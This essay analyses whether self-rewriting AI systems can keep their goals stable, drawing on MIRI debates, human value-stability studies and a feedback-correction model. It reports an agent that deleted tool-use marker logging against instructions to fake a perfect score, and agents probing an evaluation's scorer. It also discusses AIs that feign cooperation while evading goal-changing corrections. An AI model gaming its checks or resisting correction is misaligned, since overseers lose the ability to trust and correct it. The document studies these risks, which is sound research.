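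The agents' hours also show how much they rely on people. In March 2026 agents worked more hours than Anthropic's staff for the first time, and by August the agents that employees directed interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees. Yet agents spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. This is closer to Drexler's picture of AI services under human direction than to an AI that rewrites itself. The figures also show no sign of the reluctance that Salib predicted, but people assign the tasks, so the figures are weak evidence of what an AI would do if it were free to decline.

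The nonprofit METR, which measures AI capabilities, studied the pace of progress at Anthropic from inside the company between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Using Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, it estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 since October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the current improvement to the use of AI in research and development, mainly as an assistant to researchers. If we treat the speed-up as a gain in design productivity, it equals between two and three of Christiano's 30 percent steps in a year.

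The estimate is uncertain in other ways too. METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and might exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than usual. More broadly, *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

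Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck because people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can merge. Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The reviewer is therefore a useful extra check, but far too unreliable to work alone. If competition led a developer to let its AI approve changes without human review, far more of its everyday edits would become rewrites in Yudkowsky's sense. N would rise from tens towards millions, even if the number of new models stayed the same.

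## Whether humans show that values can last without proof

An AI needs proof only if nothing weaker can give it enough confidence in its rewrites, and people seem to manage with something weaker. They learn, change their habits and revise their opinions for decades without proving that these changes are safe, and most still care about much the same things afterwards. Sinick based an objection to MIRI's argument on how well people keep their goals, and Christiano based one on how well they reason.

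### Two arguments from human beings

In the 2013 discussion of the tiling paper, Sinick wrote that people constantly make small modifications to themselves without serious trouble. He granted that their goals shift somewhat over the years, but thought that anyone determined enough could usually stay near what they first wanted. He asked why an AI would be different. He also saw no need to give an AI unlimited freedom to rewrite itself, since it would be enough to start with good goals and keep them fairly stable. If limits on rewriting held the AI back, he suggested, it could work on how to lift them safely, or people could do so together with an AI below human level.

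A defender of the paper replied that humans don't make billions of modifications in sequence, so their example can't show that human-quality reasoning is good enough for an AI that does. A rough calculation supports this. Someone who changed one habit or opinion every day for 80 years would make about 29,000 changes. Suppose that one person in a hundred ends up with drastically different goals as a result. The chance of failure per change is then about one in 3 million, which is very low for a process with no formal safeguards. But an AI that made a billion changes, each with that chance of failure, would fail more than 300 times on average.

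Sinick asked in turn why an AI would need billions of modifications when people don't. If it needs only tens of thousands, the invented rate above is good enough, so his analogy depends heavily on the number of rewrites.

In his essay on Arbital, Christiano treats approving a successor as an ordinary case of reasoning under logical uncertainty. This is uncertainty about facts that logic already settles but nobody has had time to work out, such as what a long program will do. In his model of delegation, an AI that shares our values and reasons as well as we do can judge a successor on its merits. He therefore expects researchers to solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, and thinks they can probably delegate whatever remains to the AI itself. His argument doesn't rely on anyone's record of keeping their goals.

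Christiano also denies that people trust themselves in the way that causes the Löbian obstacle. The obstacle arises when a formal system is used to establish that everything it proves is true. People don't assume that all their own conclusions are true, and rely on their thinking only as far as experience has shown it to be reliable. Christiano thinks an AI should treat its own judgements much like those of a wise colleague, as evidence that may be strong but that new considerations can still overturn.

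Humans may show that such a reasoner can exist, but this account doesn't explain how to build one. One commenter on *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, an online post from the same period, objected to the inference that a problem can't be important if humans already solve it. The commenter was hopeful that some natural formal framework captures human reasoning, but pointed out that nobody yet had one that could express the thought "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality".

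Christiano's model also requires the AI to be well calibrated, so that events it rates at 1 percent happen about 1 percent of the time. People can check their calibration for weather forecasts or elections, but not for risks of one in 100 billion, because that would take hundreds of billions of judgements at that level. An AI that reasons as well as we do may therefore be unable to tell a risk of one in a million from one in 100 billion by judgement alone. If it knows this, it will decline a long series of changes, or look for a method that gives more confidence than judgement does. It would then be behaving as Christiano says it should, while still demanding extreme confidence.

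### What people leave unchanged

Muehlhauser raised a version of Sinick's objection in MIRI's 2013 interview with Fallenstein. He described a man called John Doe, whose mind has no logical architecture. John feels that he could modify himself many times and keep his original goals if he had enough computing power and plenty of time to think about each change. If John is right, there are ways to preserve goals that don't involve mathematical logic.

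Fallenstein thought John was underestimating the difficulty. With present technology, people can't alter the design of the brain they run on, though many have the impression that they modify themselves all the time. The changes they do make are tiny compared with the difference between a human and a chimpanzee. She expected a self-improving AI to make changes far more fundamental than the relatively few that evolution has made to our brains in the last five million years. She thought John would probably lose his values if he attempted a long chain of such changes, however carefully he reasoned. She could imagine him succeeding only if he reached the same extreme confidence at every step that she wanted from an AI, and she thought he would have to do that by proving theorems and having a computer check them.

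Muehlhauser gave two replies to people who say that humans modify themselves without changing their goals. He said that people's goals and values change quite often, and that people hardly modify themselves at all. His own change from fundamentalist Christian to scientific naturalist greatly altered how he handled evidence and argument. But his brain's dopamine system kept using the same temporal-difference learning algorithm, which adjusts expectations whenever a reward is better or worse than predicted. As far as anyone knows, none of his brain's core algorithms changed significantly.

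Fallenstein agreed that people's values change, but said the changes are small compared with what a new architecture could produce. Committed environmentalists may come to oppose environmentalism, but people don't become "triangularists", who believe that morality requires every everyday tool to be triangular. Murder and its condemnation both occur in all human cultures. She thought that changes to a mind's architecture could easily be fundamental enough to make the urge towards non-triangular tools, and the condemnation of that urge, just as universal.

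These replies weaken Sinick's analogy considerably. If people's goals change while their learning machinery stays the same, there is little reason to expect goals to remain stable when the machinery changes too. However, Muehlhauser's example is also a problem for anyone hoping to secure an AI's goals by protecting its core code, because new evidence and arguments changed his worldview while his core algorithms stayed the same. Proving that a learning algorithm will survive a rewrite would not by itself establish what the algorithm will later learn.

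The replies also apply less to some rewrites than to others. If an AI keeps its architecture and only trains on new data, the change resembles Muehlhauser's loss of faith more than the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Sinick's analogy is therefore more useful for AIs that learn within a fixed design than for Yudkowsky's seed AI, which could redesign everything about itself.

### The emulated Steinhardt

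Steinhardt also argued, in another 2013 exchange, that people have some fairly reliable way of reasoning about how they and others will behave, whether or not they prove things, so someone should explain why AI would be fundamentally different. He thought it wasn't enough to distinguish rules of thumb from logical proofs, because many of the logical obstacles also apply to rules of thumb.

Fallenstein used a thought experiment to try to locate their disagreement. Suppose researchers make a whole-brain emulation of Steinhardt, a program that copies his brain in enough detail to think as he does. The emulation wants to become superintelligent and save the world without losing its values. It tries to make billions of mostly small changes to itself, using careful but imperfect human reasoning, and eventually better-than-human reasoning, to decide which are safe.

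She expected the emulation either to fail, by ending up with very different values or ceasing to function, or to think hard about how much confidence each change requires and how much ordinary reasoning can supply, and give up long before the billionth change. Formally verified proof was the only way she knew for a human to become confident enough about most of the changes. She said she would think the Löbian obstacle less important in practice if someone made a convincing case that an emulation could get through many modifications by ordinary reasoning.

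Steinhardt did not offer such a case, because he didn't think the safety of emulations described their disagreement well. He objected that the argument for studying Löb's theorem is very abstract, and that it is unintuitive that human reasoning would run into the obstacle the theorem describes. He thought good practice called for concrete examples, and he had not seen MIRI produce any. Every example he could think of, from his own and his colleagues' work in AI and program verification, counted against the argument.

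Fallenstein replied that she didn't expect ordinary human reasoning to run into the Löbian obstacle either, but she expected it to provide less confidence than necessary. The obstacle mattered only because formal proof, the one plausible remedy she knew, runs into it. She could describe toy AIs that meet the obstacle, but not a self-rewriting general AI that does, because nobody could write down any general AI that works in the real world.

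Her next guess was that he accepted that human reasoning can't safely modify itself a billion times, but took its existence as a sign that some similar kind of reasoning could, without being subject to Löb's theorem. Steinhardt said this was essentially right, apart from some hedges. Fallenstein thought such reasoning was possible but not very likely, and asked how anyone would find it. By the end, they differed mainly over where researchers should look. Steinhardt's demand for concrete cases is a good reason to hesitate before building a research programme on Löb's theorem, but it doesn't address her prediction about the emulation.

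### What the dilemma assumes

In Fallenstein's story, the emulation loses its values only if its reasoning adds a new risk at each change. As with the false axiom, a possible flaw in its whole method of judging changes would not make failure nearly certain. But she stipulates that the reasoning is imperfect, and even a sound method allows occasional slips. The emulation could catch many slips by having 100 copies of itself review every change. The copies would still share any mistake that Steinhardt always makes, but shared mistakes don't compound as the formula requires, at least if they matter equally at every change.

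The story also has nobody who could restore the emulation after a failure. The emulation could keep a copy of its original self, but a version that had lost its values might not want to restore it, so some other person or system would need the power to do so. Another participant in the same exchange warned that fairly reliable reasoning is good enough only if one failure can't ruin all the later predictions. Steinhardt answered that people go on making correct predictions after incorrect ones, and that an agent thrown into disarray by a single wrong prediction probably wouldn't function for long anyway. The participant replied that this is why an AI needs far more reliable predictions to keep working at all, since a mistake about how a change to its decision-making will affect it can influence everything it does afterwards. People who wrongly predict what they would do in some situation act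 on the mistake only in that situation, and they can still get by if they are right on average.

Steinhardt was right about ordinary mistakes, since any agent that survives among people has to tolerate thousands of them. The other participant was describing a much smaller class of mistakes, those that damage an agent's ability to notice mistakes. Fallenstein's prediction depends on these being common enough to matter over billions of changes, and the thought experiment includes no estimate of how common they are.

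The other possibility, that the emulation stops early, may not be a failure. Suppose it accepts a total risk of 1 percent and can reduce the risk of each change to one in 10,000 through ordinary care. It can then make 100 changes. A millionfold improvement would take 53 steps of 30 percent each, with a total risk of only about 0.5 percent. Stopping after 100 large changes would therefore leave the emulation far beyond human ability. Stopping would be a failure only if superintelligence required billions of separate changes, as Fallenstein's story assumes.

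People asked about their own case tend to choose caution. In the 2018 discussion of whether AIs need near-proof to improve themselves, one participant asked another whether they would trust themselves with a key to human self-modification. The second said it would depend on the key. They would probably use a dial that raised their IQ, even though it might also raise their risk of brain cancer. But they probably wouldn't use a tool for rewriting the rules that move cells around the body, because they couldn't foresee the consequences. The first replied that in that case they would leave the tool alone, or do a great deal of research first.

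Salib expects AIs to hold back for a similar reason. But they need not hold back forever. One commenter on his argument described starting with improvements that seem very safe, such as connecting a search engine to one's brain. These would give the person experience of self-improvement and make them smarter, perhaps smart enough to prove that more fundamental changes are safe. The plan still uses proof for the later changes, but ordinary judgement is enough to start.

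### How much Fallenstein conceded

In *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, a reply to Christiano, Fallenstein (2014) accepted much of the case for delegation. She now thought the best route might be to build an agent with human-level skill in mathematical philosophy, let it improve itself a few dozen times at most, and have the resulting agent design a method of decision-making reliable enough for a full intelligence explosion.

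Fallenstein thought this could work if the first agent shared our values and reasoned as well as we do. She added a condition that Christiano had not mentioned, that the agent's design be clean enough for its makers, and therefore the agent itself, to understand it conceptually. The agent then makes ten or twenty improvements of about 30 percent each, which compound to a 13-fold or 190-fold improvement. Each version keeps running after it builds the next and monitors its successor's reasoning closely enough to catch a plan to deceive it or a step it considers a mistake. If it catches one, the successor is shut down and the fault corrected. Fallenstein thought this had a good chance of working even if the earlier versions could only detect faults and not reliably prevent them.

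She still did not consider the scheme reliable enough for an entire intelligence explosion, but her main doubt was whether anyone could build the first agent in the time available and know that they had succeeded. They would need to know that it was pursuing the goals they gave it and that its reasoning would stay reliable on surprising problems unlike any in its tests. Yudkowsky, as she reported his views, worried mostly about the goals. She found those more manageable because, in a clean design, she might be able to inspect the part of memory that stores the goals and see that the rest of the system serves them. The reasoning worried her more because nobody can test it by running a hundred intelligence explosions and counting how many go well.

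Yudkowsky at first expected that if an agent proved fifty interesting theorems, and over the next month leading mathematicians judged the proofs correct and insightful, an intelligence explosion starting from that agent would preserve its goals, whether or not those goals matched ours. Fallenstein named two kinds of problem that such a test would miss. An agent might discover that the world doesn't contain the things its goals refer to, or it might have to stop thinking of itself as standing outside the world it reasons about. She wrote that these examples shifted his view significantly. She also feared that an agent might come up with bad philosophy too rarely for testing to reveal, or only when a smarter successor prompted it.

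If we expect an agent to fail in strange situations even though it reasons as convincingly as a very intelligent person in every test, perhaps we should expect the person to fail too. Fallenstein answered that natural selection is much better than human engineers at building robust things. Animals adapt to life in cities, for example, and trees survive holes in their trunks. We have plenty of evidence that people cope reasonably well with new surroundings, but evolution may have selected for that robustness, and a generally intelligent system might not have it by default.

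Christiano replied that the skills she listed were part of making good predictions about the world, including predictions about the AIs one runs. He said a system might predict well in some contexts and badly in others, but he thought this wasn't especially likely and that the usual techniques could prevent it. He agreed with Yudkowsky that the main difficulty was building an agent with the right goals, but was less convinced that research on stable self-modification would help.

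Yudkowsky also doubted delegation because self-improvement might begin before there was a human-level reasoner to delegate to. His examples were compilers, which spare programmers from writing machine code, and the help Lenat received from Eurisko. Fallenstein thought people could probably manage this stage with a small protected layer that only they could modify. Christiano agreed that much AI research would be automated by then, though he wouldn't normally call it self-improvement.

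By conceding this, she gives up the claim that every rewrite needs something like proof. Ordinary good judgement may be enough for the first ten or twenty rewrites if the judge is as trustworthy as a good human research team. But she did not concede that humans are evidence of how easy it would be to build such a judge.

### How stable adult values are

Muehlhauser and Sinick both appealed to common experience, one to show that people's values change and the other to show that they don't change much. Psychologists have measured how much values change by giving people the same questionnaire years apart. Most of these questionnaires ask how important a person considers broad aims such as security, achievement, tradition or care for others.

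Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, followed two groups of Germans. One was a group of 1,209 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers, aged 28 on average at the start, followed for 18 years. The other was a representative sample of 19,566 people, aged 21 on average at the start, followed for 26 years. Everything they measured kept changing until about age 40. People came to care more about others and about order and tradition, and less about success and power. The activists are a test of Sinick's remark about determined people because they had taken up a cause. Their broad values changed too, although the questionnaire did not measure whether they were still committed to the cause itself.

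Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, found similar changes in values among 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 over 11 years, with larger changes at younger ages. The causes are often external. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, a 12-year study of Dutch adults, lists wars, economic crises, physical ageing, and life events such as marriage, parenthood and retirement.

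Averages can hide large changes in individuals, so psychologists also calculate the correlation between people's earlier and later scores. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 if the earlier score doesn't help predict the later one. The table includes personality trait figures from *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?*, a study of a single group of medical students. Traits such as agreeableness aren't goals, but they offer a comparison over a longer period.

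| Measure | People | Interval | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | earlier studies cited by Smallenbroek and Stanciu | six weeks | 0.75 on average |
| Values | earlier studies cited by Smallenbroek and Stanciu | one to two years | 0.56 on average |
| Values | Australian adults, cited by Smallenbroek and colleagues | two years | 0.26 (power) to 0.58 (self-direction) |
| Personality traits | 207 medical students | years 1 to 3 | 0.68 on average |
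| Personality traits | 191 medical students | years 3 to 6 | 0.69 on average |
| Personality traits | 244 medical students | years 1 to 6 | 0.56 on average |

The six-week figure suggests that much of the apparent change comes from the questionnaires. Few people revise their values in six weeks, so mood, wording and careless answers probably explain why the correlation is only 0.75. If we take 0.75 as the highest correlation these questionnaires can produce, the real correlation over one to two years is 0.56/0.75, which is also about 0.75. That still implies a noticeable change in a short time.

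If such changes simply accumulated, a correlation of 0.56 over each year and a half would fall to about 0.05 after eight years, or 0.16 with the allowance for poor measurement. Yet *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation* quotes a study by Vecchione and colleagues that followed 270 young adults for eight years and found "substantial stability" in their values, which is hard to reconcile with a correlation so close to zero. The medical students' traits provide similar but less clear evidence. Their two shorter correlations multiply to 0.47, but the correlation over the whole period was 0.56. Something appears to pull people back towards where they were, although measurement error alone could explain the students' result if it made up about a sixth of the variation in their scores.

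This is the best evidence from humans against a simple compounding model, because people's changes from their earlier selves seem partly to reverse. But it isn't evidence that their values stay fixed. The students' agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations in six years, a large shift that can't be seen in a correlation, which measures only how people stand relative to one another. An AI whose goals moved that far might no longer be pursuing what its makers intended.

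The surveys can't settle Fallenstein's claim about triangularists either. They ask people to rate aims from a list that researchers believe all humans share, so somebody with a wholly alien value would have nowhere to record it. We can still safely say from everyday life that nobody turns into a triangularist.

### Ten generations

The closest human parallel to building a successor is raising a child. According to Smallenbroek and colleagues, the family is the most important influence on values in early childhood, and children begin by copying the preferences of people who matter to them. As they grow more independent, their values increasingly reflect their own goals. Parents therefore pass on their values imperfectly, and they can't inspect a child's mind to see what was lost.

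Suppose that children resembled their parents as closely as adults in these studies resembled themselves one to two years later, with a correlation of 0.56. This is probably generous. If each generation learned only from the one before, the correlation between the first generation and the one ten generations later would be

0.56^10 ≈ 0.003

which is practically nothing. Even a correlation of 0.9 per generation would leave only 0.35. If family transmission were all that held values in place, someone's values would tell us almost nothing about those of their descendants 250 years later.

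Societies nevertheless show a great deal of continuity over such periods. People still love their children, resent cheats and admire courage. A simple model explains how both can be true. Let m be the average value in a society, and suppose that

child's value = m + r × (parent's value − m) + chance

where r is the correlation between parent and child. A family that starts two standard deviations above the average can expect to be only 0.006 above it after ten generations when r is 0.56. But the average stays at m however many generations pass, and would do so even if r were zero. Each generation acquires m again from sources outside the family line.

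One of these sources is biology. Every child is born with a human brain, including the reward system that Muehlhauser mentioned, and so finds much the same things pleasant, painful or frightening. Schools, laws, religions and employers also teach and reward similar values in people from very different families. Smallenbroek and Stanciu describe a theory that adults change as they take on social roles, mostly in ways that make them functioning members of society. Finally, people who live at the same time face the same economy and crises. None of these influences requires a parent to prove anything about a child.

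They can also move m. Smallenbroek and colleagues cite Inglehart and Welzel, who argue that economic development makes people care less about conformity and tradition and more about independence and new experience. Ten generations ago, many people accepted slavery and the legal subjection of women. Most of us are glad those values did not last, but a designer who had wanted to preserve them exactly would have to count the change as a failure.

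An AI has one clear advantage over parents because it can copy its stored goals without error, though a successor may interpret them differently. But it may lose the supports that keep m stable in people. An AI that redesigns its own learning algorithm gives up the counterpart of a shared biology, and one that acts alone or grows too powerful for anyone to influence is no longer answerable to institutions. The human record therefore gives some support to Sinick's view for AIs that keep their architecture and continue to work among people who can correct them. It gives very little support for the machine in Fallenstein's example, which has rebuilt itself many times and spread through the solar system.

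## Holding goals in place by continuing feedback

People keep many of their values partly because other people go on correcting them. An AI's overseers could do the same by watching what it does and correcting it for as long as it runs. The AI would then not have to copy its goals faithfully through every rewrite, just as a ship doesn't have to leave port on a perfect heading if someone is steering. This correction comes from outside the AI, whereas in a basin of attraction the AI's own dispositions pull it towards good goals.

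### Drift with and without correction

Let x be the deviation of the AI's goals from the intended ones. Suppose each rewrite adds a random error to x, typically 0.01 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. Without feedback, the errors accumulate as a random walk, as they would without a basin, and the typical deviation after a million rewrites is 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10.

Now suppose that feedback removes a tenth of the existing deviation at each rewrite:

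new x = 0.9 × old x + error

Each correction multiplies the variance (the square of the typical deviation) by 0.81, and each error adds 0.0001 to it. The two effects balance at a variance of 0.0001/0.19, or a typical deviation of about 0.023. The deviation reaches that level within about 20 rewrites and is still there after a trillion.

The feedback can be much weaker than this. If it removes only a thousandth of the deviation each time, the typical deviation settles at about 0.22. The overseer's judgements can also be quite inaccurate. If each one is wrong by a random amount of typical size 0.1, ten times the error a rewrite adds, the typical deviation rises only from 0.023 to 0.032. The proposal is attractive because none of these requirements is nearly as strict as keeping the chance of failure to one in 100 billion.

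Feedback can even deal with the rare, large errors that the compounding-failure argument is about, if the AI still accepts correction and does no irreversible harm in the meantime. For example, a sudden deviation of 5 falls below 0.05 in 44 rewrites.

The model relies on the feedback measuring the right thing, the AI still accepting it, and the overseer remaining able to judge the AI's work.

### What feedback cannot correct

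Suppose the overseers' measure is off by a constant amount, so that they see no deviation when x is 0.5. The feedback then removes a tenth of the distance between x and 0.5, and the goals settle around 0.5 with the same small spread of 0.023. Stronger feedback only moves them there faster. The overseers' readings are close to zero, so they have no reason to suspect an error. For example, if the people who rate an AI's answers prefer flattering ones, collecting more ratings from them will not make the AI less flattering.

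Feedback can correct a steady bias in the rewrites but not one in the feedback itself, so a bias in the rewrites is much less serious. If every rewrite pushes the goals 0.001 in the same direction, a million rewrites without feedback move them 1,000 away. If feedback removes a tenth of the deviation after each rewrite, the deviation levels off at 0.01, where each correction cancels the next push.

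If the feedback stops, the random walk starts again. The typical deviation is about 1 after another 10,000 rewrites and about 10 after another million, no matter how long the feedback had worked. Deviation also builds up between corrections when feedback is infrequent, though less severely. If an AI rewrites itself so quickly that people can correct it only once in every 1,000 rewrites, the typical deviation just before a correction is about 0.73, compared with 0.023 when they correct it after every rewrite.

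The compounding-failure argument can therefore also apply to the AI's acceptance of correction. Suppose each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of permanently ending that acceptance. Over a billion rewrites, the AI will almost certainly stop accepting correction. For a 99 percent chance that it never stops, the chance of failure at each rewrite must again be about one in 100 billion.

But the designers now need to preserve only the AI's responsiveness to correction, which may be much simpler than a full account of human values. If they can also keep the means of correction where the AI's rewrites cannot change it, the risk of losing it may depend little on the number of rewrites.

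### Human input, approval and amplification

In the 2018 discussion, the participant who expected bad changes only to make an AI less competent also expected constant human input to keep the AI's evaluation of its plans sound. The participant suggested building an AI that helps people do what they want, helps them work out what that is, and keeps learning from them, so that people would act as a control mechanism for it. The participant advised against building an AI that pursues our values by itself for a billion years, since nobody is trying to do that and we don't know exactly what our values are.

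The researcher on the other side gave the example of a spacecraft that has to explore distant galaxies for a billion years without a critical malfunction. The researcher thought this would be far harder without general intelligence on board, because the builders could not otherwise give the craft a sufficiently general way to correct its course. On this view, people become confident about a very long task by putting something in charge that can respond to whatever goes wrong, rather than by getting the whole plan right in advance.

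Christiano has proposed an approval-directed agent, which would depend on feedback for every decision. It chooses the action that it expects its overseer to rate most highly after careful thought, whereas a goal-directed agent chooses the action that it expects to best achieve its goal. An approval-directed agent has no separate long-term goal that it must copy into its successors. If its predictions of the overseer's ratings begin to drift, new ratings can correct them. It also has less reason to disable the feedback, since the overseer would presumably rate that action very low.

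An overseer must understand an action to rate it sensibly, which becomes difficult once the AI is more capable than the overseer. Christiano proposes addressing this with iterated amplification. A person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of the current AI, each working on a smaller part. This team is slower than a single AI but should be more capable than the person or the AI alone. Training then produces a new AI that imitates the team's answers or earns its approval. Copies of the new AI replace the old ones, and the process repeats, so the overseer becomes more capable along with the AI.

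The method depends on whether people and AIs can divide hard problems into parts they can judge separately, and whether training preserves the team's good judgement. Each round is a rewrite, and a mistaken standard in one team can pass to the AI that helps form the next team.

### Dewey's assessment

Daniel Dewey led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of MIRI. In *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017), he assessed MIRI's attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles, including how an AI could reason about more powerful successors. He gave this work about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if it reached maturity and they did little other alignment research, and about a 10 percent chance once he took other research into account.

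Dewey's main alternative was "learning to reason from humans", which he based heavily on Christiano's writing. Developers would train an AI directly to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or earn human approval. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed. The AI could also learn to recognise unfamiliar situations and consult people more often in them. Dewey was about 75 percent confident, with a question mark after the figure, that other research, and this approach in particular, was more promising than MIRI's.

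He quoted Christiano's argument that such an AI would not need to understand people perfectly, because even a vague understanding is enough to guess that the user would not approve of being killed. Christiano described the right behaviour as surrounded by "a massive crater of ‘good enough’ behaviors", such as asking the user what to do and not manipulating them, which eventually lead to the same place. This is the basin of attraction again, and here the user's answers help move the AI towards the right behaviour.

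Dewey described his arguments as loose and gave three reasons for not being more confident. Learned rules of reasoning might make it much harder to align an AI far more powerful than people. Parts of MIRI's work might be necessary for reliability after all. The approach could also have problems that nobody had noticed, because researchers had done very little work on it. He expected some failures to appear in early systems, where researchers could learn from them, but was fairly sure that others would appear only in very capable ones. His numbers compare research programmes and don't measure how long feedback would keep an AI's goals in place.

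One commenter worried that Christiano's approach looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had examined it. Christiano replied that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise easily, and that many of their problems would also arise for MIRI. For instance, MIRI's approach would also have to divide cognitive work into smaller steps.

MIRI's side replied to Dewey that it did not expect an AI's code to need a literal proof of safety before it was worth running. It was more concerned about seemingly small early design decisions that would make the resulting system very hard to align. Its example was the way the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which was chosen in the early 1970s and still causes security flaws. Programmers have had decades of feedback about that choice, but so much software depends on it that they can't easily undo it. An early mistake of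 this kind in the feedback process itself would act like the constant bias in the model.

### A billion years of oversight

The researcher who had started the 2018 discussion agreed that relying on human input was probably fine for less ambitious systems, and that nobody at the time should have been trying to build an AI that would pursue our values for a billion years. But an aligned AI that had gone through an intelligence explosion would eventually have to do that, and the researcher did not expect human input to be enough.

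The researcher had two reasons to think that people would eventually build such an AI. More powerful systems bring large benefits, so there will always be an incentive to build them. And the most powerful ones will probably improve themselves without human involvement, because people would slow them down. A society might hold back for a while, but over a billion years some rogue actor would probably build one.

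The researcher's estimates reflect the same distinction between modest and ambitious systems. They concern zero-shot reasoning, the post's term for reaching justified high confidence about something new on the first attempt. The researcher gave only about a 20 percent chance that people need to formalise such reasoning before they can build AI able to make a decisive difference to the world's safety, and about an 85 percent chance that they need to do so before they can build a self-improving AI that they could know to be safe.

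The other participant expected progress to be gradual enough that people would have help from AIs much smarter than themselves by the time an intelligence explosion was under way. The participant could imagine a safe AI of this kind that remained corrigible and so did not need a finished account of human values.

For people to have a 99 percent chance of keeping feedback for a billion years, the yearly chance of permanently losing it can be no higher than about one in 100 billion. For the same chance of keeping it for 50 years, the yearly risk can be as high as one in 5,000. Feedback could therefore be a reasonable temporary arrangement, even if nobody can make it permanent, as long as people use that time to find something more reliable.

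The researcher thought that if countries coordinated reasonably well on AI at all, there was a 50 percent chance they would also coordinate on intelligence explosions, and about an 80 percent chance if AI developed much more slowly. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether people would have enough time and could restrain themselves during it.

### Judging and correcting a superintelligence

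Fallenstein points out that nobody can test in advance how an early rewrite will turn out once the AI is superintelligent. This is a serious objection to relying on experiments. Feedback doesn't require predicting the outcome, because the overseer can wait and respond to what the AI does.

Waiting is no use if the first serious mistake is irreversible, or if the overseer can't recognise it. An AI working across interstellar distances would also have to wait years for each answer from Earth. Fallenstein's argument is therefore strongest for the late, powerful systems she had in mind, and weaker for an early AI whose overseers can inspect each piece of work before it has any effect.

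An AI may also resist feedback meant to correct its goals. Omohundro's claim that self-improving systems tend to protect their utility functions, cited at the start as a reason to expect goals to stay stable without feedback, also applies to an AI whose goals are slightly wrong. For example, people who might stop the π-calculating machine in MIRI's interview are a threat to its goal, so it has a reason to resist them.

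Partial resistance to correction does little damage in the model. An AI that accepts only a hundredth as much correction drifts about ten times as far, but its deviation stays bounded. However, the model assumes that the AI resists every correction by the same fraction. An AI that understood the process could accept harmless corrections and evade the ones that would change its goals. It would look cooperative to overseers while the deviation that mattered most went uncorrected.

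Approval-directed agents are meant to avoid this conflict by having no goal to defend, but training might not produce such an agent. An AI with a different goal could also earn high ratings as long as that served its goal, and no one could distinguish it from an agent that cared only about approval from the ratings alone.

### Tests in place of proof

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what feedback can do for a system that rewrites itself. Schmidhuber's original machine requires proofs, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues considered impossible in practice for most changes to an AI. They used scores on programming tests instead.

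Their system started with a simple coding agent built around a fixed language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each round, an agent read the logs of its own test results, proposed an improvement and edited its own code to produce a new agent. The system ran the new agent on programming tasks and added it to an archive if it could still edit code. High-scoring agents were more likely to become the parents of later ones, but every agent in the archive had some chance of being selected.

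Over 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate on tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The improvements also carried over to another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the best new agent solved 59.5 percent.

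None of these rewrites came with a proof, and some made the agent worse. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. A poor rewrite did no lasting harm because the archive preserved the earlier versions. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and let the system build only on its latest working version, a bad change made later improvements harder. The tests were also fairly noisy, since a score of 50 percent on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points. As in the model, feedback with random errors was still good enough to guide a long series of changes.

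The experiment provides much less evidence about goals. The rewrites changed the agent's tools and procedures but not its language model, the part that had learned what to value. The agents also could not edit the tests, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that some newer systems can also edit the procedure for modifying the agent. Those systems have more room to improve, but feedback has fewer fixed parts to rely on.

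A separate experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows what happens when the score measures the wrong thing. With very long inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a made-up tool use and its result, such as a report that all the tests had passed. The researchers set the system to eliminate this fault. They had the software insert markers whenever the agent really used a tool, so the scoring program could detect an invented use if the markers appeared in the model's own text.

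In a run of 150 rounds, one agent honestly reduced the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications, so a reader who saw only the scores would have chosen it, but it had not solved the problem. It had removed the logging of the markers, against explicit instructions not to change them, so the scoring program had nothing to detect. The researchers had hidden the scoring program's code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible.

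People discovered the cheating by reading the agent's code, which gave them a second source of feedback. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a self-improving system could include a part that it cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. This would help keep the feedback running, but a fixed evaluator with a constant bias would hold the system's goals in the wrong place. Agents have also shown interest in the scoring process outside small experiments. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that attacked another company during an evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

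### Safety drift in self-evolving agents

Researchers have begun to measure whether agents become less safe as they learn from their own experience. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) compared agents before and after they had improved themselves in several ways. In one test, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds summarising useful strategies from its past work. In another, a program spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps that a group of agents followed when writing code. The researchers then asked both systems to write harmful software.

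They also tried simple remedies. They told the first agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision in the current situation. In the second system, they added an instruction to consider safety when combining the agents' answers.

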